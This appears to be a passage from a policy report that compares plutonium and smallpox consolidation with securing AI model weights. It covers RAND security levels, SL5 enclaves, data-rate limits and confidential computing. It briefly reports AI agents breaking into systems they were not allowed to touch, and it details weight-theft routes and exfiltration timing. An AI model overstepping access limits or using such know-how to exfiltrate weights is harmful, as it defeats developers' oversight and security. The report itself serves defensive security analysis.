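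Having the HEU in one safe did little to answer the inspectors' main question, which required old records, access to any place they asked to see, and help from people who had worked at the plant. Consolidation can destroy such evidence if a government demolishes the emptied buildings and throws away their files. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws on his experience as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. His first lesson is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analyzed it thoroughly. Governments that close sites should therefore keep the operating records and let inspectors take samples before demolition begins.

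South Africa was also a fairly easy case, because its program was small and its government wanted inspectors to believe it. Syria's false declaration of its chemical weapons shows what can happen when a government does not cooperate. Even an honest declaration from a large nuclear power would be hard to confirm. In 2010 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that Russia would have 88 tons of weapon-grade plutonium available for weapons after disposing of its declared surplus, give or take 8 tons, or 1,000 significant quantities. Putting every declared kilogram in one store and letting inspectors count it perfectly would not reduce that uncertainty unless Russia also opened its production records.

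Consolidation helps in one way, by making a violation easier to prove. If a treaty requires all plutonium to be in a single store, a container found anywhere else is a violation, and the government cannot claim that it was about to declare the site as a legitimate one. Inspectors still have to find the container.

### Checking plutonium that inspectors may not see

Nuclear powers have another reason to restrict inspections. The shape, mass and isotopic composition of the plutonium in a warhead can reveal how the weapon works. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping others to build weapons.

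The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to get around this with the Trilateral Initiative, launched in September 1996. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium and HEU removed from the two countries' weapons programs, without learning any secrets. Their solution was an "information barrier", in which an instrument would detect neutrons and gamma rays from a closed container and a computer would compare the results with agreed reference values. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the system would check for the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its amount. Inspectors would learn only whether the container had passed, and would then seal and monitor it.

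The host and the inspectors both have to trust the measuring equipment. Inspectors may worry that equipment built by the host will pass every container, whatever is inside, while the host may worry that equipment built by the inspectors secretly records the measurements. American, Russian and IAEA scientists worked on the problem together and had a prototype ready to demonstrate by 2009.

An information barrier also makes the accounts less precise. Suppose it confirms only that each container holds at least 2 kilograms. If 1,000 containers pass, inspectors know that the store has at least 2,000 kilograms, but it might have 4,000. The host could have removed 1 kilogram from every 4-kilogram container before the first inspection, and all of them would still pass. After inspectors seal the containers, item accounting can show that they stay where they are. Together, these checks may confirm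 that a country has set aside a promised minimum, but they cannot show how much plutonium it has left for weapons.

The negotiators discussed using this system at new central stores. The IAEA reported four rounds of talks on the Mayak store in the Urals, and its talks with American experts about a store at Savannah River were well advanced. But neither country had made a legal commitment, as Shea (2001) pointed out in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. The initiative ended in 2002, and inspectors never put either country's material under the system.

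The United States had its own dispute with Russia about the store at Mayak, which it had helped pay for. It wanted to confirm that the plutonium going in came from dismantled weapons and would not be used in weapons again. Russia was reluctant to allow measurements that might reveal secrets. Melting down the weapon parts first would have hidden their shape, but it would also have made it much harder to show that the plutonium came from weapons. The two governments never agreed on how to monitor the store, and Russia began loading it in 2006. The modern building probably protected the plutonium better against thieves, but the United States could not verify what was inside.

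American officials probably had more leverage before the store was finished. A government that pays for a central store in another country and wants to inspect what goes into it should settle the inspection rules before construction begins.

The IAEA's voluntary offer agreements with the nuclear powers would not fill the gap, because they let a government withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement could still be the basis for something stronger. Russia seems unlikely to sign it soon. In 2025 it formally withdrew from its agreement with the United States to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, according to The Moscow Times' *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money* (2025).

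## What changes when the asset can be copied?

Inspectors can count plutonium because it can't be copied. Smallpox virus is harder to track because a laboratory can grow more from a small sample. An AI model is harder still because a computer can copy it exactly in minutes. Governments consolidated smallpox more thoroughly than they ever did plutonium, and they still lost track of some of the virus.

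### Smallpox in two laboratories and a cardboard box

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. As far as anyone knew, the virus then survived only in laboratories. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), the number of laboratories known to have it fell from 1977 onward, and by the end of 1983 only two were left, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. In 1994, Russia moved its stock to VECTOR, a laboratory in Siberia. In the late 1990s, the CDC had about 450 samples and VECTOR about 120.

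WHO has inventories of both collections and is supposed to inspect each site every two years. The latest visits listed in WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* were to VECTOR in November 2025 and to the CDC in spring 2026.

In 1996 WHO's member states set June 1999 as the date for destroying the two stocks of smallpox virus. Countries that had recently suffered from smallpox wanted the virus destroyed, while some scientists wanted to keep it for research. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized a "further, temporary" retention, and both stocks still exist.

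On July 1, 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, for his laboratory's move when he found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They contained 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. The vials dated from roughly 1946 to 1964, and the FDA could not establish who had made them or put them there (FDA 2016). The agency acknowledged that it had not fully inventoried its laboratories when WHO consolidated the known smallpox stocks, and that nobody had been responsible for the whole cold room. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

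The official smallpox stores may have been perfectly secure all this time, but scientists had collected samples for decades before anyone had a reason to count them. Better security in Atlanta could not have uncovered a box of samples in Bethesda, which was found only because a laboratory was moving, about 30 years after consolidation was supposedly complete. A deliberate search might not find others. Reardon (2014), in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, quoted the virologist Peter Jahrling: "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it."

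Guarding or even destroying the known smallpox stocks also achieves less than it once did, because the virus can now be recreated without a sample. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) explains that this is possible because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence and biotechnology has advanced.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 1,000, the owner has 992 left. The thief cannot turn 8 kilograms into 16, and police who recover all 8 end the danger from that theft. If a thief copies an AI model, the owner and the thief both have the whole model. The thief can give copies to other people, so police who seize the thief's disk cannot tell how many copies exist.

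Copying also removes one of the inspectors' best tools. In South Africa, inspectors used old operating records to estimate the most HEU the country could be hiding. Records of a training run might show that a company had made a particular model, but inspectors couldn't use them to work out the maximum number of copies.

Inspectors can discover a plutonium theft on their next visit because a container is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors can compute the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but copying the file doesn't change it. The owner has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it later in records of who opened the file and what data left the network. A skilled intruder may have tampered with those records.

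One leaked copy of a model's weights can undo the protection of all the others. Thieves who have taken a bomb's worth of plutonium from one store must commit another theft to make a second bomb, so guarding the other stores still matters. Once a thief has a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies no longer keeps the model from that thief. It may still keep the model from other thieves, but only until somebody passes on the stolen copy.

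AI companies have ordinary reasons to copy model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, note that weights need protection during training, research and internal use, in online services, and on customers' premises. Keeping fewer copies, like closing nuclear sites, helps by reducing the number of people and machines with access, but a company that waits too long loses much of the benefit.

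Suppose each copy has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year. A company keeps 50 copies for six months and then deletes all but five. The chance that at least one leaks during those six months is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^(50 × 0.5) = 11.8 percent

The five remaining copies would take five years to create the same risk. A state that consolidates its plutonium slowly still protects whatever has not been stolen, but if a company takes too long to consolidate its model weights, someone else may already have a copy by the time the five sites are secure.

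### Fourteen minutes on a fast connection

Plutonium has to travel in a vehicle, past guards and sometimes past radiation detectors. In Kazakhstan, just packing the HEU took several weeks. The weights of a large AI model take up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second could transmit them in:

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

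That is a little over 13 minutes, or 14 if addressing and error checking add 5 percent to the data. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would take about 22 minutes. These times assume that nothing slows the transfer, but a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network.

Fast connections also make it easy for a company to move its own weights to a safer site. But moving a file between sites means copying it and then deleting the original. If someone forgets to delete the original, the company has one more copy to protect. Shipping plutonium doesn't create this problem, because the same material can't be at both sites.

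Destruction is harder to prove for the same reason. When Russia blended down HEU from its weapons, inspectors could in principle measure the HEU that went in and the low-enriched uranium that came out. Inspectors who watch a company shred a disk know only that the weights are no longer on that disk. Copies could remain on a backup, a researcher's test server or a customer's machine. Even if inspectors searched every computer the company owned, they could miss a disk in a drawer, much as the FDA missed the boxes in its cold room. So no known inspection could confirm that a company had deleted a model everywhere. Inspectors could instead count chips, the physical part of an AI system.

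### What stolen weights are worth, and for how long

Plutonium does not become safe on any timescale that matters to a government, since half of the main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium remains after 24,000 years. Smallpox virus has probably become more dangerous in storage, because fewer people are now immune to it. A stolen AI model will work as well in ten years as it does today, but its value to a thief depends on how far ahead it is of what the thief could get legally, and by then much better models will probably be available to everyone.

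Thieves who take model weights also have less left to do before using what they stole than thieves who take plutonium. In Bunn's 2006 example, a terrorist group that had obtained nuclear material or a weapon had only a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working bomb. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone with a frontier model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research.

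A thief still needs hardware to run the stolen model. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Kimi K3, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has published a configuration with 64 or more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla says most people who have the file cannot run the model. The hardware requirement would stop most people working alone, but not a government or a company with its own data center, and perhaps not a criminal group that could rent one.

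The thief would also escape the developer's supervision. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that anyone who holds the weights can weaken or remove a model's safety behavior, and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). A running model can also act by itself, unlike a canister of plutonium. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems they were not supposed to touch.

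### Catching up without stealing the weights

Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, others could still find ways to build a model with most of the same capability.

One option is to steal the algorithmic insights used to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 350 in a year. A developer a year behind on algorithms could catch up by using nearly three times as many chips or by stealing the ideas.

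Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made all its later models much more useful. It would have needed chips, data and good engineers, which many thieves don't have. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because somebody else discovers them or finds something better.

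A good idea can leak more easily than a model because it can fit into a sentence, while a model may take up a terabyte. Experts at a RAND workshop said that something as important as the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Moving all the researchers into one secure building would reduce eavesdropping, but more of them might then learn all the sensitive ideas.

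Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work into compartments so that each person knows only part of it. At the strictest level, the rules forbid remote work, much travel, and working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might have to live on site. These rules would slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be burdensome, but disagreed about when it would be justified.

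### Learning from a model's answers

Another way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can try it with any model it can use as a customer.

A rival that trains on a model's outputs never needs the weights, and the outputs take up much less space. A million answers of 750 words each come to about 4.5 gigabytes of plain text, less than half a percent of a terabyte. An online service sends out that much if a million customers each ask one long question. A developer can look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, but it cannot keep the answers inside a secured site without closing the service.

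Distillation works only if the rival has a reasonably good model to start with and enough computing power to train it. That model learns only from the answers the rival has collected, so it may do badly on problems those answers don't cover. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined distillation with other techniques, and its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests while reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek need not have used an American company's answers, because a developer can distill its own reasoning models. The savings may also be smaller than they look, because DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments.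 Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

### Models that anyone can download

The easiest way to get a capable model is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's estimate in September was 4.4 months, although Mozilla promotes open models and one of its executives has called its report partly advocacy. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

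The real gap could be wider, because developers may tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, says public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could really be nearly eight. It also says private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting open models run those models badly. People with little hardware are further behind than the averages suggest. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

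If anyone can download a model about as good as a closed one four months after the closed model's release, a thief who steals the closed model on release day gains a four-month head start, but stealing it three months later gains only one month. The developer might still want to protect its investment, but the public would have much less reason to worry about the later theft.

Publishing weights also creates the same problem as a leak, but on a larger scale. Users can copy the weights, remove their safeguards and run them in private, and the developer cannot take them back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also recognizes that open models let users keep their data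 private, save money and rely on a model that no provider can change or shut down.

### Are a few months worth protecting?

Expensive vaults can be worth paying for even if others will catch up within months, partly because defenders can use the time. Suppose a new model is very good at finding serious flaws in software, and its developer gives it to defenders first. If they fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 59 percent of the original total after four months and 79 percent after seven. But a thief who takes the weights on the first day can start looking for flaws before the defenders have fixed any.

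The available time may be somewhat longer for hacking than for AI in general. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI based the upper end on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from the previous November, while the best closed models nearly completed the attack. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than its tests of individual skills because they covered fewer scenarios. It warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

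An average lag also may not apply to the most dangerous models. A company that usually publishes its weights might hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or its government might forbid publication. Closed models would then be the main source of that capability, and stealing one would give the thief an advantage that could last for years. That advantage would end as soon as any developer published a comparable model.

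The lag depends partly on security. If every leading model leaked on the day it was finished, anyone could have the best weights and there would be no lag. The four-month lag is therefore not evidence that protecting weights is pointless, since companies' protection may be part of the reason it exists.

Official US advisers reached a similar judgment about smallpox in 1995. According to the Institute of Medicine, they concluded that destroying the known stocks would "lessen but not eliminate" the threat, and they also wanted strong preparations against disease. Countries still guard the two known stocks even though others may exist and the virus's sequence is public.

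For AI, the case for strict protection is strongest when a model has dangerous abilities that no open-weight model can match. The developer needs to limit the number of copies before the model is finished, because consolidating them later cannot undo a leak. It can relax this protection once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things, although it may still want to protect the techniques it is using to build its next model.

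## How would model weights be kept in a few secured sites?

A developer that wants to keep a model in a few places first has to find all its copies. During training, the weights are in the memory of the chips. The developer also saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, to storage at regular intervals, so that it can resume from the latest one if something breaks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers save often. A developer that saved a checkpoint every three hours during a 90-day training run and deleted none would end up with 720.

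Late checkpoints may be nearly as good as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls each checkpoint a portable copy of the model and finds that existing security standards do not cover checkpoint systems well enough.

After training ends, developers make more copies of the weights for research, internal use, cloud partners and customers who run the model on their own premises. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centers (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

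Serving a model to the public requires many more copies of its weights. Chips generate text by repeatedly reading the weights from memory, so each group of chips that answers requests needs a complete copy. The recommended minimum for Kimi K3 is eight chips, which would together hold one copy. A company using 80,000 such chips in groups of eight would have 10,000 copies in memory, whether the chips were in one building or 50.

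Moving to fewer sites therefore does little to reduce the number of copies of the weights in chip memory. But those copies disappear when the chips lose power, while a checkpoint or a file on a laptop lasts until somebody deletes it. A developer can delete many stored copies without closing any data centers.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) defined the scale of security levels that later proposals use. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the top three also require several independent layers of defense in case some fail.

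| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of how it protects weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, with copies tracked | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, with use only through a restricted interface | 2 |
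| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, with supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine classes. Four of the classes cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing the main defenses. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks, physical access, compromised suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Strong protection against one class does not make up for weak protection against another.

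Less secure extra copies are only one of the 38 attack vectors. But RAND recommends centralizing the copies from SL2 upward and treats this as a prerequisite for many other measures, since a company can't monitor a copy it has forgotten about.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A restricted interface is a partial solution because it lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the weights, so many more people can use the model than could steal it.

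### What a developer could do within a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls for reaching the middle level. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. They are meant to protect against organized criminals and insiders, so a company that adopted all of them would still be vulnerable to the best state hackers.

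RAND adapted the controls from a large, widely used catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach. It found that the most common security standards are sound but were not designed for AI training. For example, they rely heavily on inspecting data that enters or leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside the building. The networks that connect those chips often have no point where a security tool could inspect the data.

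NIST's own document, SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, is at an earlier stage. NIST published it as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. It analyzes threats as a basis for later guidelines, and its recommendations are general. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It covers only the computing environment, not buildings, power and cooling equipment, suppliers or staff.

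The management zone deserves as much attention as the storage for the weights. Administrators use small built-in controllers to restart and repair servers remotely, and these work beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software may not detect an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because they can act on their own with access to internal systems. They recommend continuous checks on every user and program, detailed logs, and human approval for critical actions, all of which a developer could implement at one site or at many.

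Guo and Tomlinson's draft also describes a trend away from consolidation. Developers now train single models across several data centers because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers with dedicated optical fiber so they can work on the same model almost in real time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these long connections give attackers more opportunities to intercept data.

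### Inside an SL5 facility

The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. Their March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

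This design is mainly for a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. Such a company may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. All the protected work takes place on a network with no outside connections, so models on it can't serve the public.

That network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers may work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave must be within a single facility. A company may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. The standard therefore doesn't limit the number of sites, although it makes each one expensive. The group has not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

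The building rules come from American standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only if safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an employee inside. The rules ban phones, cameras and all wireless equipment. They also apply to any office where employees can access the protected network. Engineers could therefore keep working in San Francisco while the weights were elsewhere, but their office would become another secured site.

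Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to protect the weights even from the computers that contain the chips. A chip should prove its identity, run only code the company has approved, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering. No commercial AI chip meets all these requirements yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and chip companies generally do not promise to stop someone with physical access to the hardware. New security features take years to design, so developers would have to agree on them with manufacturers early.

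The staffing rules sort employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees. Ten sites would need at least 84, even if each had only one protected area. Insiders are among the most serious threats, so a company with fewer sites has an advantage because it needs fewer people with unescorted access.

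It is unclear whether a private company can vet these people well enough. It can check records and interview references, but it lacks a government's investigative powers and access to intelligence. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that American security clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that much of its technical staff was foreign. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. Her group's draft leaves open whether SL5 will need government help with vetting, and whether a company's certification of its own buildings has much value. The failures at Y-12, where officials relied on contractors' self-assessments, are a reason for outside inspection.

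### How fast data may leave

An enclave can let answers out while making it very slow to remove the weights, because answers are short and models are large. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit still applies if an intruder has defeated every other defense undetected.

A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 14 minutes. Limiting the connection to 1 megabit per second would stretch that to about 93 days, even if the thief used all of it. The limited connection could still carry about 2.4 million 750-word answers a day, which may be plenty for a company's own researchers. A thief might settle for a compressed copy, which works slightly worse but takes less time to send, so the limit should leave a wide margin.

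A popular public service is much harder to protect by limiting outgoing data. Sending 100 million such answers a day would take 450 gigabytes, so the limit would have to be at least 42 megabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in a little over two days.

Serving a model from fewer sites makes the weights quicker to steal, because each site has to send out more answers and so needs a higher limit on outgoing data. If 40 sites shared the work equally, each could have a limit of about 1 megabit per second, and a thief inside one of them would need 89 days to send out the weights. A company could get the same protection in a single building by dividing it into 40 enclaves with separate limits, as long as a thief who entered one could not easily enter the others.

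The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right, depending on the use. A limit suits an internal research model that produces modest amounts of text, but not a mass-market service or a model that generates video. It also doesn't stop a rival from learning from the model's answers, because the model is meant to send those out.

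The SL5 draft would cause the most difficulty for training across several sites, which have to continually exchange updates that are often about as large as the weights. Employees would have to carry large updates between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible, and suggest only speculatively that some kinds could manage with one exchange a day. They have asked for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be made safe enough instead. Unless the rule changes, a developer that wants to train at SL5 will probably need one site with enough power for the entire run.

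### A data center that only runs finished models

Running a finished model is simpler than training one, because the weights no longer change and the software can stay the same. In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centers, which would be built only to run finished models and would meet SL5. The design has four main elements.

1. **Partitions.** The facility divides its computers into separate parts with different jobs. The part that receives requests from outside, for example, does not need access to the weights.
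2. **One-way links.** Devices called data diodes connect the parts and let data travel in only one direction. In a simple version, an optical fiber has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder can't use the incoming link to take anything out.
3. **Formally verified exchanges.** Answers still have to leave, and weights could leave the same way. Engineers therefore write strict rules for what may pass between the parts and prove mathematically that the system follows them. They might prove, for instance, that the outgoing link accepts only messages below a certain length. A proof covers only the rules that the engineers wrote down, so an acceptable message could still contain hidden data.
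4. **Fixed, minimal software.** The facility has only the functions it needs, from the overall plan down to the circuits. This leaves less for an attacker to exploit and less for engineers to verify.

The same features make the facility inconvenient. Limited connectivity would rule out most AI agents that browse the web or work in a customer's systems. Fixed software would slow improvements, because engineers would have to verify each change, and restricted physical access would slow repairs. RAND therefore recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government agency that already keeps its documents on an isolated network could use one with little disruption, but a company selling a chatbot or a coding assistant would be unable to offer most of its product.

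RAND believes that proven technology is enough to build such a facility today. This is a big change from 2024, when RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and from 2025, when Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at SL5. The facility's narrower purpose explains much of the difference. However, RAND is still asking others to start detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the separate technologies rather than on experience with a complete facility.

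### What the leading developers say about their security

AI companies publish only some of what they do to protect weights, partly because the details would help attackers. They write mostly about access and networks, and less about how many buildings hold the weights.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems containing its weights, but did not disclose the limit. It also required two people to authorize access. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research network could send data only to approved internet destinations and that access to stored weights needed several approvals. In an older policy statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that other organizations used its most capable models through an application programming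 interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests without receiving the weights.

Google DeepMind planned in mid-2025 to use SL2 on RAND's scale for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, also found that OpenAI's framework did not commit to specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies' actual security may have been better than their published commitments.

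Outsiders can only estimate how good developers' security was. In May 2025 Thiergart thought, based on her own contacts with the companies, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. RAND has also suggested that most leading developers might already follow the practices at the lower levels of its related scale for algorithmic insights. Both assessments are vague, and the companies have had time to improve since Thiergart made hers. Neither suggests that any developer was close to SL5.

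Nevo gives two reasons companies spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind competitors that spend less on security. American nuclear operators behaved similarly until the government imposed expensive rules. RAND has since studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, looking for methods that could work for AI.

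Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. He would start with small pilot facilities that only run finished models. In an emergency, these could also hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training, though moving it there could not undo an earlier leak.

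### Encryption that works at any site

Confidential computing could protect weights without gathering them in a few places. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the data center's staff and operating system cannot read.

A developer could send encrypted weights to a data center but keep the key. The chip there would produce a signed record of its identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation. The developer's key server would release the key only if everything in the record matched an approved version. The chip would then decrypt the weights inside its protected area. Someone who stole the disk, or bribed an administrator to copy it, would get an unreadable file.

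A hundred data centers could then store the encrypted weights, and the developer would mainly need to protect the key server and the chips that had received the key. It could also withhold the key from any site it no longer trusted. Cloud partners could run a model without being able to read its weights. A joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic applies this idea to both the model and users' data.

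The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for large-scale use. It has spread since then. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18 percent of organizations were using it in production and 57 percent were testing it. The survey covered organizations in general, so it is only weak evidence of how many frontier models have this protection.

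Confidential computing also has gaps, which matter most when the attacker is a state. Vendors generally do not claim that commercial versions can withstand physical attacks on the chip, and a state might reach the hardware through a supplier or an employee. Approved programs can also leak weights if an attacker runs individually harmless operations in an order that reveals them. Every site would probably use the same few kinds of chip, so one serious design flaw could expose them all. For the most dangerous models, encryption therefore still has to be combined with guards and careful control over who touches the machines, which are easier to provide at a few sites.

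### Fewer sites or better locks?

Keeping model weights at fewer sites helps mainly against break-ins, tampering and local insiders. It helps much less against stolen passwords, flawed software or a compromised supplier, because a hacker on another continent may be able to reach one data center as easily as 20.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer serves a model from 20 sites. Each site has an independent 0.2 percent chance a year of leaking the weights, and there is also a 2 percent chance of a leak through software or accounts that all the sites share.

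| Policy | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 20 sites, no change | 5.8% |
| Cut to 4 sites | 2.8% |
| Keep 20 sites, halve both kinds of risk | 3.0% |
| Cut to 4 sites and halve both kinds of risk | 1.4% |

Closing 16 sites achieves about as much here as encryption and access limits that halve the risks everywhere. But closing sites does not reduce the risk they share, just as it doesn't for nuclear sites with the same guard contractor, so it achieves less if more of the danger comes from remote hacking. The 2024 list of attacks suggests that remote and shared weaknesses are a large part of the problem, though it doesn't show how often each type of attack succeeds.

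For most commercial models, developers should start with measures that work regardless of how many sites they use. They can delete stray copies and old checkpoints, move the remaining copies off personal machines, cut the number of people who can copy the weights, and limit outgoing data. RAND thinks a developer can put RAND's SL3 controls in place within a year, and most of the benefit would remain if the developer later opened more data centers to serve more customers.

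A few sites make more sense for a model that a hostile state would put great effort into stealing. SL5 buildings, staff and hardware cost too much to duplicate at dozens of sites, and training at that level may have to happen at one site anyway. The company would also need a secure backup elsewhere, since a fire or an attack could destroy the only copy of the weights.

If the developer trains a model in an SL5 enclave and then sends the weights to 50 ordinary data centers to serve customers, a thief will target the data centers instead. To protect its strongest model, the developer would have to reserve it for internal use or a small number of isolated customers, and sell the public a weaker one whose theft would matter less. That would mean giving up revenue from its best product, which few companies are likely to do unless their competitors have to do the same.

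## Would gathering AI chips in declared sites make an agreement verifiable?

If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know that the others were complying. Under most proposals, they would check by counting chips rather than model weights, which are too easy to copy and hide. A large group of chips uses a lot of electricity, and governments can easily calculate how much training a given number of chips could do in a month.

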